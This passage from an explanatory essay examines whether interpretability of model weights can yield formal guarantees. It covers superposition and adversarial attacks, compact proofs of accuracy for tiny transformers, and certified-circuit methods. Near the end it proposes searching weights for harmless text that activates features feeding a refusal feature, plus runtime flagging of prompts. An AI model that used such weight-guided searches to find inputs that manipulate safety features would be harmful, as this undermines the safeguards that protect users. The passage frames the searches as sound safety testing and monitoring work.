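In the experiments, the model's vulnerability to attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of concepts stored per dimension. More training data might not help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with 80% of the input's length.

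The toy result does not show how serious the problem is in language models. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and note that other good explanations exist. Their attacker could adjust every concept directly, while someone writing a prompt can only choose tokens. There may be no text that activates the worst 100 features together. Still, the experiment shows that weights with little effect on ordinary inputs can be exploited, so a worst-case proof can't simply ignore them.

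### Compact proofs of model performance

Researchers have used their understanding of a model's weights to prove claims about its performance, though only for very small models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The analysis needed no transcoders, so it had no reconstruction error, and the inputs and outputs were numbers that needed no labels.

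The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. The researchers found both parts of this mechanism in fixed weights. One matrix gives the attention score for each pair of numbers, and the other gives the effect of an attended number on the output.

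Each proof combines a program that calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights with an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The others take much less computation, but they have to assume the worst case for accuracy wherever the explanation leaves something out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". The interference example takes the same kind of step by assuming that the worst 100 features are active.

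| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Separates attention, copying and the direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also groups cases and limits some parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Does the same without the "mean+diff" trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Approximates the direct path with a simple limit on the error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

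The second proof takes much less computation because the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is correct on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be correct on the sequences that combine them.

The "mean+diff" trick helps with a problem that also affects the interference limit. If a proof bounds $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ from below by minimizing each part separately, $y$ can take one value in $f$ and another in $g$, which no real input allows. The trick moves the average effect of $y$ in $g$ into the first part, which removes most of the mismatch when $z$ has little effect. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%. A similar limit on interference would need to use the fact that some features can't be active together.

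Small errors that build up across components were a harder problem. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole product is very accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that neural networks often have no short explanation for why errors don't build up. If so, the problem would probably be much worse for millions of features across dozens of layers.

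These proofs also concern average accuracy over all inputs. A model with 99.92% accuracy still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and an attacker needs only one of them. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic estimates of the typical case. In the interference example, this would give about 0.2 instead of 8. Such an estimate would be much more informative about ordinary text, but it assumes that nobody has chosen the input to make the errors add up.

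### Guarantees over smaller sets of inputs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes grading explanations by compact proofs, since a more faithful explanation should allow a tighter bound or a shorter proof, and cites two later papers that use this method. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that work on compact proofs remains limited to small models, as does related work by Hadad and colleagues, whose method finds circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs.

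Other researchers make more limited claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automated solver to check whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on a declared set of inputs. If they differ, the solver returns a counterexample. The aim is to verify individual circuits, not whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) starts from one input and proves statements about attention for a bounded set of changes to that input, such as whether the same tokens continue to receive the most attention.

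*BlockCert* (2025) applies a formal theorem to TinyLlama, an open language model. The Lean 4 proof assistant checks the theorem, but it depends on error limits for each block of the model that come from measurements on a set of prompts. The proof may therefore be sound and still give no guarantee for an untested prompt on which the errors exceed those limits.

### Uses that do not need a proof

Fixed weights could still help researchers find failures, because one bad input is enough to disprove a claim about all inputs. For the refusal feature, a researcher could list the unrelated features with the largest weights into it, then search for harmless text that activates several of them. Raw weights would be better for this than filtered ones, because they include connections that were never active in the corpus.

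There is some evidence that this approach can work. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues had trouble finding attacks by gradient descent because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, which left little gradient to follow. Calculating the attacks directly from the weights worked better. In a real language model, Gao and colleagues used their analysis of a bracket circuit to predict correctly that long lists would cause mistakes. Researchers could test whether virtual weights help in the same way by comparing a search guided by them with an ordinary automated search using the same amount of compute. A search that finds nothing would be only weak evidence for a safety claim, because it might have missed a counterexample.

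A developer could also check the claim on each input as it arrives. The target's input on a particular prompt is an exact sum once it includes attention and the measured errors, so this check needs no worst-case assumptions. If the refusal feature fires and little of its input comes from features for harmful requests, the system could flag the prompt for review. This would cover untested prompts, but it would still depend on correct labels and require running the transcoders alongside the model.
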